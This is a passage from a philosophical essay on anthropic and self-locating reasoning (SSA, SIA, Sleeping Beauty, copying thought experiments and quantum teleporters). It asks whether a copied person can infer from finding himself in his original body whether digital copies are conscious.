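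A defender of SSA can reply that most people who use the rule will get the right answer. If C is true, 99 of the 100 conscious successors find themselves in a computer and correctly conclude that the copies are conscious. One successor was bound to be BioDave, and only he reaches the wrong conclusion.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

One argument for SIA uses a device from Elga, who shortens a delay until it disappears. Suppose Dave's 99 duplicates are flesh and blood, so nobody doubts they can be conscious. The clinic follows one of two plans, and Dave gives each a credence of 1/2. All 100 people wake up on both plans. On the first they all stay awake, but on the second a gas puts the duplicates back to sleep after five minutes. Dave keeps his eyes shut, and after five minutes he is still awake. That was certain on the first plan and had a probability of 1/100 on the second, so his credence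 in the first plan should now be 100/101.

The delay can be shortened to one minute, then one second, then nothing, at which point the duplicates on the second plan never wake up. It is hard to see why this last step should make Dave's credence jump back to 1/2. Yet SSA has this result if it samples people, because duplicates who never wake up are not in the reference class. Sampling moments of experience would avoid the jump, but then his answer would depend on how long everybody stays awake afterwards, which seems irrelevant.

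Some people object that Dave cannot learn anything from being awake, since he could never have found himself unconscious. *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality* quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer's reply that your existence is plainly evidence that your parents were fertile, although you could never have observed the alternative.

The best-known objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's version, two cosmological theories are equally plausible on the ordinary evidence. One predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. If an experiment then seems to refute that theory, he tells the physicists they have made a mistake, because the chance of error or fraud is much greater than one in a trillion.

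Dave could behave in the same way. If the clinic ran a trillion programs, SIA would make him almost certain, before he opened his eyes, that computers can be conscious. If his sister told him that a consciousness meter had detected nothing in the computers, he would assume the meter was wrong. This seems a ridiculous way to settle a question in the philosophy of mind. But Dave would be this presumptuous only while he thought he might be a digital mind himself. Once he saw his hands, his credence that computers can be conscious would return to 1/2, and he would take the meter seriously.

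Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this implication, partly because SSA leads to scientific presumption on a comparable scale. Neal thinks it is right to favour the theory that predicts more observers if the universe is the same size on both theories. If they disagree about its size, he thinks the example is too extreme to support a clear conclusion. The clinic seems closer to his first case, since the building and the computers are the same whether or not the programs are conscious. *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a critique of SIA, concludes that several arguments for the rule are flawed or, at best, inconclusive.

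*Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality* offers a more principled way to resist. It argues that the number of observers should affect our credence in chance events, such as the result of a coin toss, but not in theories about how the world works. Suppose you are the only conscious being and sleep most of the time, while a machine produces a series of letters. On theory A, it wakes you once in a thousand letters, and you see an E a third of the times you wake. On theory B, it wakes you once in a million letters, and you see an E two thirds of the times you wake. You never remember earlier awakenings. Only the proportion of your waking moments in which you see an E matters, so if you wake up and see one, your credence in B should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, even though theory A would give you 500 times as many experiences like this one.

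Computationalism is a theory in this sense, so simply waking up would not support it. But the same method then tells Dave to look at the proportion of conscious successors who see a body, which is 1/100 on C and 1 on U, and that takes him down to 1/101. So this way of avoiding SIA's initial rise commits him to SSA's fall. (The two rules divide people in the same way over Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about a coin toss and a memory-erasing drug.)

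### Looking only at what happened

The third view avoids both the rise and the fall. One of Turchin's readers defends something like it, arguing that the description of the experiment already lists who will see what, so people learn nothing new by turning out to be someone on the list. Some philosophers reach a similar result by denying that there are any probabilities about who one is.

Applied consistently, the view implies that people can't learn things they plainly can. Suppose all 100 successors are conscious, and the clinic has painted either 99 of their rooms blue and one red, or 99 red and one blue. Dave wakes up in a blue room. He should be confident that most of the rooms are blue. But some successor was certain to see a blue room either way, so if that is all he has learned, he should still think the two arrangements equally likely. Neal describes a similar problem for science.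 In a large enough universe, somebody gets each possible misleading result, so the fact that somebody got a given result is not useful evidence.

Neal keeps the third view but uses much more detail. Dave should update on the fact that somebody exists with exactly his present memories and sensations, including the itch in his left foot. In practice, no two successors would have exactly the same ones. If each has a tiny chance ε of having exactly these, the chance that at least one does is about 100ε if C is true and ε if U is true, so his credence in C rises to about 100/101. When he sees that he is in the original body, he updates on the fact that somebody with these sensations is in that body. This has probability ε on both hypotheses, so his credence returns to 1/2. Neal's rule gives the right answer about the painted rooms and usually agrees with SIA, without needing a reference class.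 But if the copies were identical in every detail, it would keep Dave's credence at 1/2 throughout.

So Dave can treat finding himself in his own body as strong evidence that his copies aren't conscious only if he rejects both SIA and Neal's rule and uses a reference class that contains his copies and few other people.

### Waking up in the computer

Suppose instead that whoever wakes up sees the room through a camera and hears his voice come out of a loudspeaker. If he is conscious, he knows that C is true, because if U were true, there would be no conscious being in a computer. He does not need to decide between SSA and SIA.

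Turchin thinks that finding you are a copy would prove nothing, at least about identity, because a copy gains no new information. He recognises that this looks inconsistent, since if finding that you are the original is evidence for one view, finding that you are a copy should be evidence against it. He replies that someone who steals a $100 bill from a table is probably a thief, but that leaving it there is no evidence of honesty. But leaving it is weak evidence of honesty. If a thief would take the bill half the time and an honest person never would, leaving it lowers the probability that someone is a thief from 1/2 to 1/3.

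On SSA, with his eyes shut, Dave expects to see a body with probability 0.505, which would lower his credence in C to 1/101, and to find himself in a computer with probability 0.495, which would raise it to 1. The two results balance exactly, because the average of these credences, weighted by their probabilities, is his starting credence of 1/2. Finding himself in a computer, the usual result for a conscious copy, would be decisive, but the significance of seeing a body, the usual result for an original, is open to dispute.

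The decisive result does not help anyone outside the computer, because an unconscious copy would claim to have the same proof. BioDave, the one successor everyone believes to be conscious, does not get the proof himself. Technicians could write the copy's memories into his brain, but he would remember the proof just as clearly if the copy had been unconscious.

### What follows from not being digital

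Some people think a version of this experiment has already happened. Turchin has a large digital footprint and would like people in the future to recreate him from it. He thinks they might, and that the resulting minds would know they were digital. He argues that if those copies were him, he should expect to find himself as one of them, but he finds himself in a human body in 2025. He thinks this suggests that either his digital copies will not be him or there will not be any. A third possibility is that there will be many copies and none will be conscious.

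A LessWrong essay, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. If conscious AIs will fill the future, nearly all observers are AIs, and it is surprising to be human. So perhaps there will be few AIs, or they will not be conscious. The essay's author calls it a musing and is most inclined to think such reasoning is a poor way to predict the future.

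Pereira instead concludes that we will probably not create superintelligent AI. He argues that if we create one, there will probably be many, and their minds would then account for most of the conscious experience there ever is, but we should expect our own kind of mind to be fairly typical. He considers the possibility that such systems would be unconscious, but he does not accept John Searle's argument that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, since individual neurons do not understand anything either.

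Animals are a problem for Pereira because they vastly outnumber people and many are probably conscious, which already makes a human being a very atypical observer. He responds by weighting minds by how much experience they have, much as we say the Earth's surface is mostly water even though there are more countries than oceans. Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, instead uses the fact that animals outnumber people to argue that most animals are not conscious at all.

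Standish starts with an objection to his own reasoning. He was born in Australia, which has about a fiftieth of China's population, and it would be absurd for him to conclude that Chinese people are unconscious. His answer is that the question is badly posed. About 80% of people are not Chinese, so not being Chinese is unremarkable. He prefers to ask about body mass, which does not depend on how we draw borders or classify species. From ecological data, he estimates that the number of animals of mass m is proportional to m^(−3/2). If every animal down to a microgram worm is conscious, the probability that a random one weighs more than 10 kg is

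(10 kg / 1 μg)^(−1/2) = 10⁻⁵.

Standish is 99.7% confident that not all animals down to the size of nematode worms are conscious, after allowing for not knowing how many large conscious animals there are. For animals down to the size of ants, the figure is 99%. For mammals it is only about 90%, which he does not regard as significant.

His answer about China does not remove the oddity. On SSA, with all conscious people as the reference class, the probability that an Australian finds he is not Chinese is 1 if Chinese people are unconscious and 0.8 if they are conscious. He should therefore still multiply his odds that they are conscious by 0.8. The change is small, but it is in the wrong direction and for a silly reason, since the size of a population is no evidence of whether its members feel anything.

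A comment on the LessWrong essay gives the SIA reply with numbers. Suppose there are two possible universes, each with 10¹¹ humans who create AI that kills them. In universe A, the AI is conscious and multiplies into 10⁵⁰ conscious beings. In universe B, it is unconscious. SIA first favours A by a factor of about 10³⁹, because A has that many times more observers. Finding that you are human then favours B by the same factor, leaving even odds. The reasoning is the same as in the clinic example, but with larger numbers. The comment adds that if both universes existed, half of all humans would be in each, so humans who felt sure they were in B would be wrong half the time. The essay's author replies that this counts only humans, and that among all observers only about one in 10³⁹ would be wrong. Both counts are correct, but the accuracy of AIs is little reassurance to someone who already knows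 she is human.

The other reply is to question the reference class. If the class contains only humans, being human is no evidence about any other kind of mind. Standish acknowledges that one might restrict the class to beings who can understand this kind of argument, and that his paper could be read as a study of who belongs in the class rather than who is conscious. If ants were never in the class, the fact that he is not an ant is no evidence about whether they are conscious. Future digital minds raise the same question, and these arguments, unlike the clinic case, don't have a clear boundary for the class.

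All of these arguments also assume that we know we are not digital. DigiDave can tell that he is digital because he sees his loudspeaker, but a mind in a detailed simulation of the twenty-first century would seem to have a human body. Thomas imagines someone who thinks that, if she is not in a simulation, there is a 90% chance that nobody like her is simulated and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every ordinary one. The expected ratio is then 10 to 1, and Thomas shows that if she has no other relevant evidence, the odds that she is simulated are at least that high. Anyone who thinks that conscious simulations of our own century might be common should therefore hesitate to use "I am biological" as evidence. Discovering that people in our world are running many simulations would not necessarily make it more likely that we are simulated. If each of 100 simulated worlds contained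 another 100, and the nesting stopped there, 99% of all worlds would contain no simulations, so finding some might even suggest that we were not in one.

### Neurons as a lucky draw

Our own case counts against conscious computers in the arguments from not being digital, but Vacchablogga's *Anthropic bias and the basis of consciousness* (2020) considers an argument in which it counts in favour. The argument supports functionalism, the view that any system with the right functional organisation is conscious, whatever it is made of. Suppose you choose a material at random, build something with the organisation of a human brain out of it, and find that it is conscious. If only 1% of materials could support consciousness, you would have been very lucky, so probably most materials can. Our own brains might seem to be a random choice of this kind, because evolution would have used any material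 that worked.

The author once believed this argument and now rejects it. However few materials support consciousness, every conscious being will find that it is made of one of them, because anything made of another material would not be conscious to notice. The same reasoning would prove that most planets are habitable, since the one we live on is. We can only say that we are a random sample of conscious beings, so it is no surprise that we are conscious.

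The author still thinks a different argument for functionalism probably succeeds. Some respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey thought it implausibly parochial to suppose that only non-digital materials could support consciousness. This judgement concerns how plausible the hypotheses are to begin with, so it does not depend on treating our brains as a random draw.

Including unconscious systems in the sample, so that we might have been any system with this organisation, does not rescue the argument. As Vacchablogga also points out, an unconscious system organised like a human brain would believe that it was conscious. No system in the sample would ever find that it was not conscious, so finding that we are conscious is still uninformative.

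The same point applies to Dave if the only evidence he can use is that he believes he is conscious. Whether C or U is true, there are then 100 such believers in the clinic, and the probability that a random one has the body is 1/100. So even on SSA, seeing his hands gives Dave no reason to change his mind about which hypothesis is true.

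## How copying differs from tossing a coin

If the 99 programs the clinic started are conscious, all 100 successors woke up, and no random draw picked one of them. Dave's test, however, depends on treating the 1 in 100 figure for waking up in the original body as the chance of winning a lottery, so we need to know how far copying resembles a real chance event.

### Washington and Moscow

Marchal (2001) describes a simple case in a mailing-list message headed *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*. A machine in Brussels scans a traveller and destroys his body, then machines in Washington and Moscow each rebuild him. Marchal assumes that people survive this kind of digital copying. This assumption is stronger than computationalism as defined here, because it covers identity as well as consciousness.

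Suppose the traveller is Dave, and before the scan he tries to predict what he will see when he wakes up:

- If he predicts Washington, his successor in Moscow will know that the prediction was wrong.
- If he predicts Moscow, his successor in Washington will know that it was wrong.
- If he predicts that he will feel himself to be in both cities, both successors will disagree, since each sees only one.
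- If he predicts that he will see nothing, he is predicting his own death, which contradicts the assumption that he survives.

So Dave cannot be certain which city he will see. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy, and it applies only to Dave's own point of view. *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, an outline of Marchal's reasoning, emphasises that everything is determinate for a third person. Dave's sister can predict with certainty that one man will wake up in each city. Dave can be certain of some things too, such as getting a cup of coffee if both cities serve it on arrival.

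Marchal's argument shows that Dave should not be certain of a single city, but it doesn't show that his credence in Washington should be 1/2, or any number at all. It also depends on the man in Moscow being entitled to mark Dave's prediction as wrong, which not everyone accepts. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, describe the philosopher Theodore Sider's view that a person is a momentary stage, connected to later stages that count as his future. On this view, Dave's predictions "I will see Washington" and "I will see Moscow" are both true, because each city is seen by one of his later stages. Only "I will see both at once" is false.

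### Ten days of copying

Suppose the experiment lasts ten days. Every evening all the successors return to Brussels, and every morning the machines scan each one and rebuild him in both cities. Each man carries a diary, which the machines copy with him, and writes W or M in it when he arrives.

After ten days there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 men, and no two diaries are the same. The number of diaries with exactly k Washington entries is the number of ways to choose k days out of ten. 252 diaries have five entries for each city, 672 have between four and six Washington entries, and one has ten. If the experiment went on for 100 days, about 96% of the diaries would have between 40 and 60 Washington entries.

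Ten tosses of a fair coin give the same numbers, with a probability of 1/1,024 for any particular sequence and 252/1,024 for exactly five heads. Most of the men therefore have diaries that look like records of coin tosses, even though the procedure involved no chance. *Superdeterminism in comics*, an online discussion, describes this as apparent randomness without true randomness.

Suppose Dave doesn't know whether the machines copied him every day or someone tossed a coin each morning and rebuilt him in only one city. If he thinks of himself as a typical successor, the probability of his particular diary is 1/1,024 on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If he accepts SIA, he would favour copying by 1,024 to 1 both before and after he reads the diary, because copying produces 1,024 times as many people in his situation.

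### What a coin has that copying lacks

If a coin toss decides where Dave travels, his sister can watch it, see which city he goes to, and estimate the coin's bias from a thousand more tosses. If the machines copy him instead, she can telephone both cities and speak to a man in each who says he is Dave, but nothing she hears would count as discovering that Dave got Washington rather than the other city. Jones and Müller make the same point about classical (non-quantum) physics. Any number proposed as the traveller's private probability of seeing one place rather than the other fits everything that outsiders could observe. Dave's sister could go through the machine repeatedly herself and keep a record, but then there would be many of her with different records.

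Successors can also meet. When the two men compare diaries, they find W written in one where M is written in the other, and they know that the machines made copies. Someone who tosses heads never meets a version of himself who tossed tails.

Another difference is that a coin can be biased. A bent coin might land heads 90% of the time, even though it has only two possible results. Nothing about two successors corresponds to this bias. The machines could rebuild nine men in Moscow and one in Washington, but this would reproduce the coin's bias only if Dave's credence should be proportional to the number of successors in each city.

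Even then, there is more than one way to assign the probabilities. Suppose the machines rebuild Dave in Washington and Moscow, and then scan only the man in Washington and rebuild him in Boston and New York. If we divide the probability equally at each split, Moscow gets 1/2 and the other two cities get 1/4 each. If we instead count the three successors at the end, each city gets 1/3. If Dave were never copied and a fair coin decided where he went at each step, the probabilities would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and having three possible results would not make them equally likely. The two methods agree in the ten-day experiment only because the machines copy everyone equally often.

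The disagreement can be enormous. If the clinic makes 99 copies of Dave one at a time, always from the original, halving the probability at each split gives him a 1/2⁹⁹ chance of remaining the original throughout, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. If it makes all 99 at once, his chance is 1/100. It would be very strange for the probability to depend so much on whether the machine paused for a few milliseconds between copies.

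Also, no physical fact determines which successor Dave becomes, whereas how a coin lands depends on how someone flicks it and how it spins. A complete description of the machines includes what each successor sees, but no further fact about which one is Dave. Jones and Müller acknowledge that one could imagine a hidden fact that makes one successor the true continuation of the traveller, but a theory with such a fact would no longer be classical physics. Both successors would answer to the same name, and no ordinary observation would favour either.

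### Freya and Wigner

Jones and Müller combine copying with a real coin in a thought experiment about two people called Freya and Wigner. Both fall asleep in a laboratory, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine duplicates Freya, and two Freyas wake up. If it lands tails, only one does. One Wigner wakes up either way. Everyone knows the rules, but nobody can see how many Freyas there are. How confident should Freya and Wigner each be that the coin landed tails?

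It helps to imagine 1,000 of these laboratories, each with its own Freya, its own Wigner and its own coin. About half the coins land heads:

| Coin | Laboratories | Freyas who wake up | Wigners who wake up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Tails | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Only 500 of the 1,500 Freyas are in a tails laboratory, so a Freya who considers herself equally likely to be any of them should have a credence of 1/3 in tails. Half the Wigners are in tails laboratories, so a Wigner who reasons the same way should have a credence of 1/2.

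Betting leads to the same answer. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket for 66 cents that pays $1 if the coin in the buyer's laboratory landed heads. If every Freya buys one, 1,000 of them gain 34 cents and 500 lose 66 cents, so together they make $10. If every Wigner buys one, 500 gain 34 cents and 500 lose 66 cents, so together they lose $160.

More generally, suppose a chance process has outcome i with probability pᵢ, and mᵢ Freyas wake up if it does. Her credence in that outcome should then be

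P(i) = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the outcomes. In the original case, tails gets (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/2) = 1/3. If heads has a probability of only 10% but produces nine Freyas, the two products are both 0.9, so her credence in each outcome is 1/2.

Jones and Müller use two assumptions to derive this formula for a single laboratory. One is Elga's principle of equal credence for positions that feel the same. With very many laboratories, the proportion of Freyas who will see each outcome is almost certain, so the principle gives each Freya a credence of 1/3. The other is that irrelevant information should not change her credence. Suppose that before the tosses, someone tells each Freya the number of her laboratory. She should keep her credence of 1/3, because the same procedure is about to happen independently in every laboratory. But from her point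 of view, she is now in an experiment with one laboratory and one coin, so 1/3 must be the right answer for a single laboratory too.

Freya and Wigner know the same facts and use the same theory, and in a single laboratory she is in a tails world exactly when he is. Yet if heads would produce a million Freyas, she should be almost certain of heads while his credence stays at 1/2. Jones and Müller prove that the two assumptions are incompatible with a principle about sharing knowledge. Under this principle, if Wigner is certain that Freya is pretty sure of something, and she has the same theory and information as he does, he can be pretty sure of it too. They suggest that the conflict looks less paradoxical if each person is asking, "Will I find myself in a world where the coin shows heads?", because "I" refers to a different person for each of them.

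SSA can make Dave disagree with his sister after he opens his eyes. Freya's disagreement with Wigner shows that SIA has a similar problem before anybody opens their eyes, because the formula, like SIA, weights outcomes by the number of people in them.

### Sleeping Beauty

Freya's situation is a version of the well-known Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which involves no copying. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell these awakenings apart. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes?

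"Thirders", including Elga, say that when Sleeping Beauty wakes, she should put the probability of heads at 1/3. There are three possible awakenings and only one follows heads, so over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads. "Halfers", including Lewis, say 1/2. They argue that she knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake up at least once, so she has learned nothing about how it landed.

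Jones and Müller describe Berry Groisman's suggestion that halfers and thirders are both right because they are answering different questions. Suppose you toss a coin repeatedly, putting one green ball in a box for heads and two red balls for tails. You add a green ball on about half the tosses, but a ball drawn at random from the box will be green only about a third of the time. The halfers are talking about tosses and the thirders about balls. This explains why both answers are attractive, but not which one Beauty should use when she wakes up once and wants to know how the coin landed.

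The positions differ further if someone then tells her that it is Monday:

| View | Credence in heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis's halfer divides her credence of 1/2 in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Learning that it is Monday rules out Tuesday, which leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3. This is uncomfortable because the researchers can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and she would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. A double halfer avoids this by keeping her credence in heads at 1/2 when she learns which day it is.

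The clinic has the same structure. If Dave's copies are unconscious, only one conscious being wakes up, like the single awakening after heads. If they are conscious, many do, like the multiple awakenings after tails. Seeing his own body corresponds to learning that it is Monday. So if Dave reasons like Lewis's halfer, he gets the same results as with SSA, and if he reasons like a thirder, he gets the same results as with SIA. A double halfer never changes his mind, like someone who considers only what has happened in the world.

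Halfers can also resist the derivation of Freya's formula. They can agree that she should say about 1/3 when there are 1,000 laboratories, since about two thirds of the Freyas are then almost certainly in heads laboratories, but hold that she should say 1/2 when there is only one. The drawback is that Freya's credence about her own coin then depends on whether there are other laboratories, even though nothing that happens in them affects her coin.

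### Is there a probability at all?

Thirders and Lewis's halfers both assume that there is a right way to divide credence among successors in the same world. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that there isn't. Her argument depends on distinguishing superficial from pure uncertainty about where one is.

Suppose you wake up without an alarm and don't know whether it is six or seven o'clock. You woke up at only one time, so you are really wondering whether the actual world is one where you slept until six or one where you slept until seven. Your body clock determined the answer, and somebody else could have assigned a probability to it.

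Suppose researchers make two identical copies of a woman and destroy the original. They dye the left copy's hair blue and the right copy's hair green, as everyone knew they would. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can wonder what colour her own hair is, even though she knows every physical fact about the experiment. An outsider cannot ask the same question. He can ask whether the woman on the left has blue hair, but he already knows that she does. No physical process assigned a particular "I" to one body rather than the other.

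If one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, the uncertainty is no longer pure. A woman with sore eyes can ask whether the blue dye is the one that stings, which is an ordinary question about the world that a chemist can answer.

Adlam thinks this explains why equal probabilities are reasonable for a die but not required for copies. We give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because we think the die and the throw are symmetrical, and we change those probabilities if we learn that the die is weighted. In a case of pure uncertainty there is no throw, so no fact could make equal probabilities right or wrong. She concludes that any way of dividing probability among the copies is rationally permissible as long as it obeys the laws of probability.

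This also gives Adlam a reply to Elga's argument about Al and his duplicate, which relies on a variant where a coin decides which of them wakes up. She says the answer in that variant doesn't carry over to the case where both are awake and no coin decides between them. Jones and Müller, who take no side on the principle, point out a related gap. If you learn that either the coin landed heads and you won the lottery, or it landed tails and you lost, you have strong evidence for tails, because losing is much more likely than winning. If you learn instead that either it landed heads and you are Al, or it landed tails and you are the duplicate, this is also evidence about the coin unless you already thought you were equally likely to be either man.

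On Adlam's view, Freya should first give heads and tails a credence of 1/2 each, since a real coin decides between them. She can then divide the half for heads between the two Freyas however she likes. So she agrees with Wigner, and Adlam thinks the same reasoning makes the double halfer right about Sleeping Beauty.

Another argument against a probability, from an online debate about repeated copying, describes the process from the inside. You go to sleep, the machine copies you, and you wake up as either the original or the copy. Whichever you are, you go through it again and keep a tally of how often you were the original. The usual reason for expecting your tally to approach one half is that most of the final successors have tallies close to one half. But this is a fact about the whole group. You can use it to predict your own tally only if you assume that you are a random member of the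 group, which is the point in dispute.

### Bets and long runs

The natural reply is that people who use equal shares do better. If all 1,500 Freyas bet on heads at the bookmaker's price, they make money as a group. If each successor in the ten-day experiment used his own diary to predict the next city, many would become confident that they were lucky or unlucky travellers, even though exactly half of the next morning's successors would arrive in each city.

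Adlam replies that the betting argument assumes Freya should care equally about every Freya's winnings. She adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert. Researchers make five copies of you, put them in comas for a year and destroy the original. They randomly assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each one in proportion to its number, so some become much heavier than others. When the copies wake up, before they can tell how heavy they are, each must bet on its own number. They are subjectively identical, so they will all place the same bet. If you care equally about all five, they should bet on 1, since two of them will win. If you think more of you is better and care about each copy in proportion to its weight, they should bet on 10.

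Caring about people by weight is eccentric, but the example shows that the bets measure how much you care about each successor. Once you have decided how much each successor's winnings matter to you, you can work out the right betting odds without learning anything else. With a coin, deciding that you want as much money as possible doesn't tell you whether the coin is fair, so you still have to examine it or toss it.

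The appeal to long runs is harder to assess, because frequencies alone never produce a probability. A fair coin can land heads 100 times in a row, and we dismiss the possibility only because we already think it improbable. So someone who treats the unusual diaries as improbable makes the same assumption we make about coins. But a thousand observers can compare their results with a coin's supposed bias and discover that they were wrong about it, whereas nobody can discover such an error about the probability of becoming the man in Moscow.

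Adlam's view has its own problem. If the machines rebuild 1,000 men in Moscow, Dave can be certain that he will see Moscow. If they rebuild 999 in Moscow and one in Washington, surely he should be almost certain. Adlam considers a similar argument about simulations and replies that "all" differs sharply from "almost all". In the first case, Dave would be certain because no successor will be anywhere else, and a single man in Washington makes that reason false rather than slightly weaker. So certainty in the first case does not require near-certainty in the second. But her view still allows Dave to be 99% confident that he will be the one man in Washington, which most people would find unreasonable. She would say that they are relying on habits learned from coins and dice.

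Her view also seems to imply that, if all the successors were identical until they looked, someone who wakes up in a blue room learns nothing about whether most of the rooms are blue. Anyone who considers only what has happened in the world faces the same difficulty, and calling the uncertainty pure does not resolve it.

### Carrying beliefs through a split

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats copying as a problem of how beliefs should change over time. On his account, a successor should start with the beliefs the person had before the split, shift each possibility forward to the position of someone who wakes up in it, and then update on what he sees. The person need not have been uncertain before the split about who he was. Ordinary beliefs need the same shift, since "it will rain tomorrow" has to become "it will rain today" overnight.

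The shift is simple when each possibility has one successor. When some possibilities have several, we must decide how much credence to give each successor's position. Freya begins with 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails. We could divide the half for heads between the two Freyas, giving 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so she remains a halfer. Or we could give each of them the whole half and then rescale the three halves to add up to 1, so each becomes 1/3 and she is a thirder.

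The same choice determines what Dave learns in the clinic. If he divides his credence in conscious copies among the 100 successors, seeing his body counts heavily against that hypothesis, as it does on SSA. If he passes all of it to each successor, he ends up with the credence he started with, as he does on SIA. An account of updating can describe the steps between falling asleep and opening his eyes, but it still needs a rule for the split.

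### Dave's likelihood ratio

Before Dave can count waking up as the original as evidence, he needs to know how likely he was to find himself in that body if the copies are conscious. Classical physics does not give him that probability. Adding Elga's principle gives 1/100, but his conclusion then depends on the principle as well as on what happened in the clinic.

Someone can be a thirder about coins without accepting SIA about consciousness, although they would need some other rule for Dave. Freya's formula would give Dave the same results as SIA, with 100 successors if the copies are conscious and one if they are not. But the derivation of the formula doesn't apply here, because it relied on many laboratories with independent coins, so that some landed heads and others tails. Computationalism can't be true in some clinics and false in others, so if the programs are all equally good, the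 copies are conscious in every clinic or in none.

If Adlam is right, the probability of waking up as the original when the copies are conscious has no correct value. Dave then can't calculate a likelihood ratio, so he should keep whatever credence he had before. Neal's use of the small differences between real copies doesn't make the test work either, since it also leaves Dave's credence at 1/2 after he sees his body. A conscious successor who found himself in a computer would still have proof that the copies are conscious, because that proof doesn't depend on a probability.

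The difference from a coin is clearer when the test is repeated. Suppose Dave's sister thinks a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair. If it lands heads ten times in a row, the likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of two heads, and anyone who watched should agree. Now suppose the clinic copies every successor once a day for ten days, and each successor writes "original" or "copy" in his diary every morning. The man who still has Dave's first body will have written "original" ten times. On SSA, this also gives him a ratio of 1,024 to 1, in favour of the copies being unconscious. But while a fair coin could have landed tails, this man was going to write "original" every morning whether or not the copies were conscious. Dave's sister could have filled in his diary before the experiment began.

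## Letting a quantum event decide who is copied or destroyed

In the clinic's tests, the man with Dave's first body was certain to wake up, so nobody could be surprised to hear from him. Turchin's main proposal, *The Quantum Mars Teleporter*, makes the original's survival very unlikely. A machine on Earth scans a traveller, and a perfect copy of him always appears on Mars. A quantum event then destroys the original with a probability of 0.999, so both men survive only about once in a thousand trips.

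Turchin makes two predictions about what the traveller will find:

- If a copy is not the original, he will always find himself on Earth, as the survivor.
- If a copy is the original, he will find himself on Mars about 99.9% of the time.

A traveller who made the trip many times and always found himself on Earth would then have very strong evidence that copies are not him.

Turchin is asking about identity, and his copy could be biological. To adapt his protocol to computationalism, suppose that Dave lies down on Earth and the copy on Mars is a program run by a computer. Like the clinic's test, this one cannot distinguish a copy who continues Dave from a conscious stranger with his memories. We again compare hypothesis C, that the copy is conscious, with hypothesis U, that it is not.

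### The chance of waking up on Earth

Suppose Dave sleeps until the quantum event is over. If C is true, he can work out his chance of waking up on Earth in two ways. He can split the probability of each outcome equally among the successors it contains, which gives Earth half of the 0.001 chance that both men wake up, or 0.0005. Or he can use Freya's formula, which also counts how many successors each outcome has. The man on Earth then gets a weight of 0.001 and the man on Mars gets 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, so Earth's share is 0.001/1.001, or just under 0.001.

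If U is true, only the man on Earth can find himself anywhere, and he has a 0.001 chance of waking up. In the other 99.9% of cases, nobody finds himself anywhere. Turchin excludes those cases, and in the remaining ones the chance of waking up on Earth is 1.

| Method | Earth, if C | Earth, if U | Ratio in favour of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, all cases | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Freya's formula, all cases | 0.000999 | 0.001 | about 1 |
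| Equal split, only cases where someone wakes | 0.0005 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Freya's formula, only cases where someone wakes | 0.000999 | 1 | about 1,000 |

If Dave starts with a credence of 1/2 in C and counts every case, his credence after waking up on Earth is between 1/3 and 1/2. If he leaves out the cases where nobody wakes, it falls to 0.1% or less. So almost all the strength of the test comes from leaving out those cases, which is called conditioning on survival.

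A rule from Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, seems to include it. They give each observer the weight w of the branch he is in, and then divide by the total weight of all the observers he might be:

P(i) = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ.

If U is true, Dave's only conscious successor has weight 0.001, which is also the total, so he is on Earth with probability 1. But the rule assumes that Dave already knows what the universe contains. It gives him one set of probabilities for C and another for U, but leaves open how he should interpret the difference in the total weight of the people who wake up, which is 1.001 on C and only 0.001 on U. If he treats that difference as evidence, as someone who accepts SIA would, then waking up at all favours C by about 1,000 to 1. Seeing the Earth then favours U by the same ratio, so he ends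 up with the probabilities for C and U that he started with.

### One successor in every branch

Some of the spread in the table arises because there are sometimes two successors and sometimes one, not because of conditioning on survival. A design with exactly one successor in every branch would remove this part of the spread.

While Dave sleeps, a scanner records him and destroys his body. A device then measures a quantum bit, which gives 0 or 1 with equal weight. If the result is 0, a machine builds a new biological body from the record, and the man who wakes up has breakfast and goes back to sleep for the next round. If the result is 1, a computer starts a digital copy, and the rounds end with the copy still running. Almost everyone agrees that a biological rebuild would be conscious, so only the digital copy's consciousness is in doubt.

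After ten rounds, the branch with ten biological results has a weight of 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024. In all the others the successor is digital.

| Assumption | Probability of ten biological results |
|---|---|
| Digital copies are conscious | 1/1,024 |
| Digital copies are unconscious, counting every branch | 1/1,024 |
| Digital copies are unconscious, leaving out branches where nobody wakes | 1 |

The likelihood ratio is 1 or 1,024, depending only on whether Dave may condition on survival. Equal splitting and Freya's formula now agree, because no branch has more than one successor.

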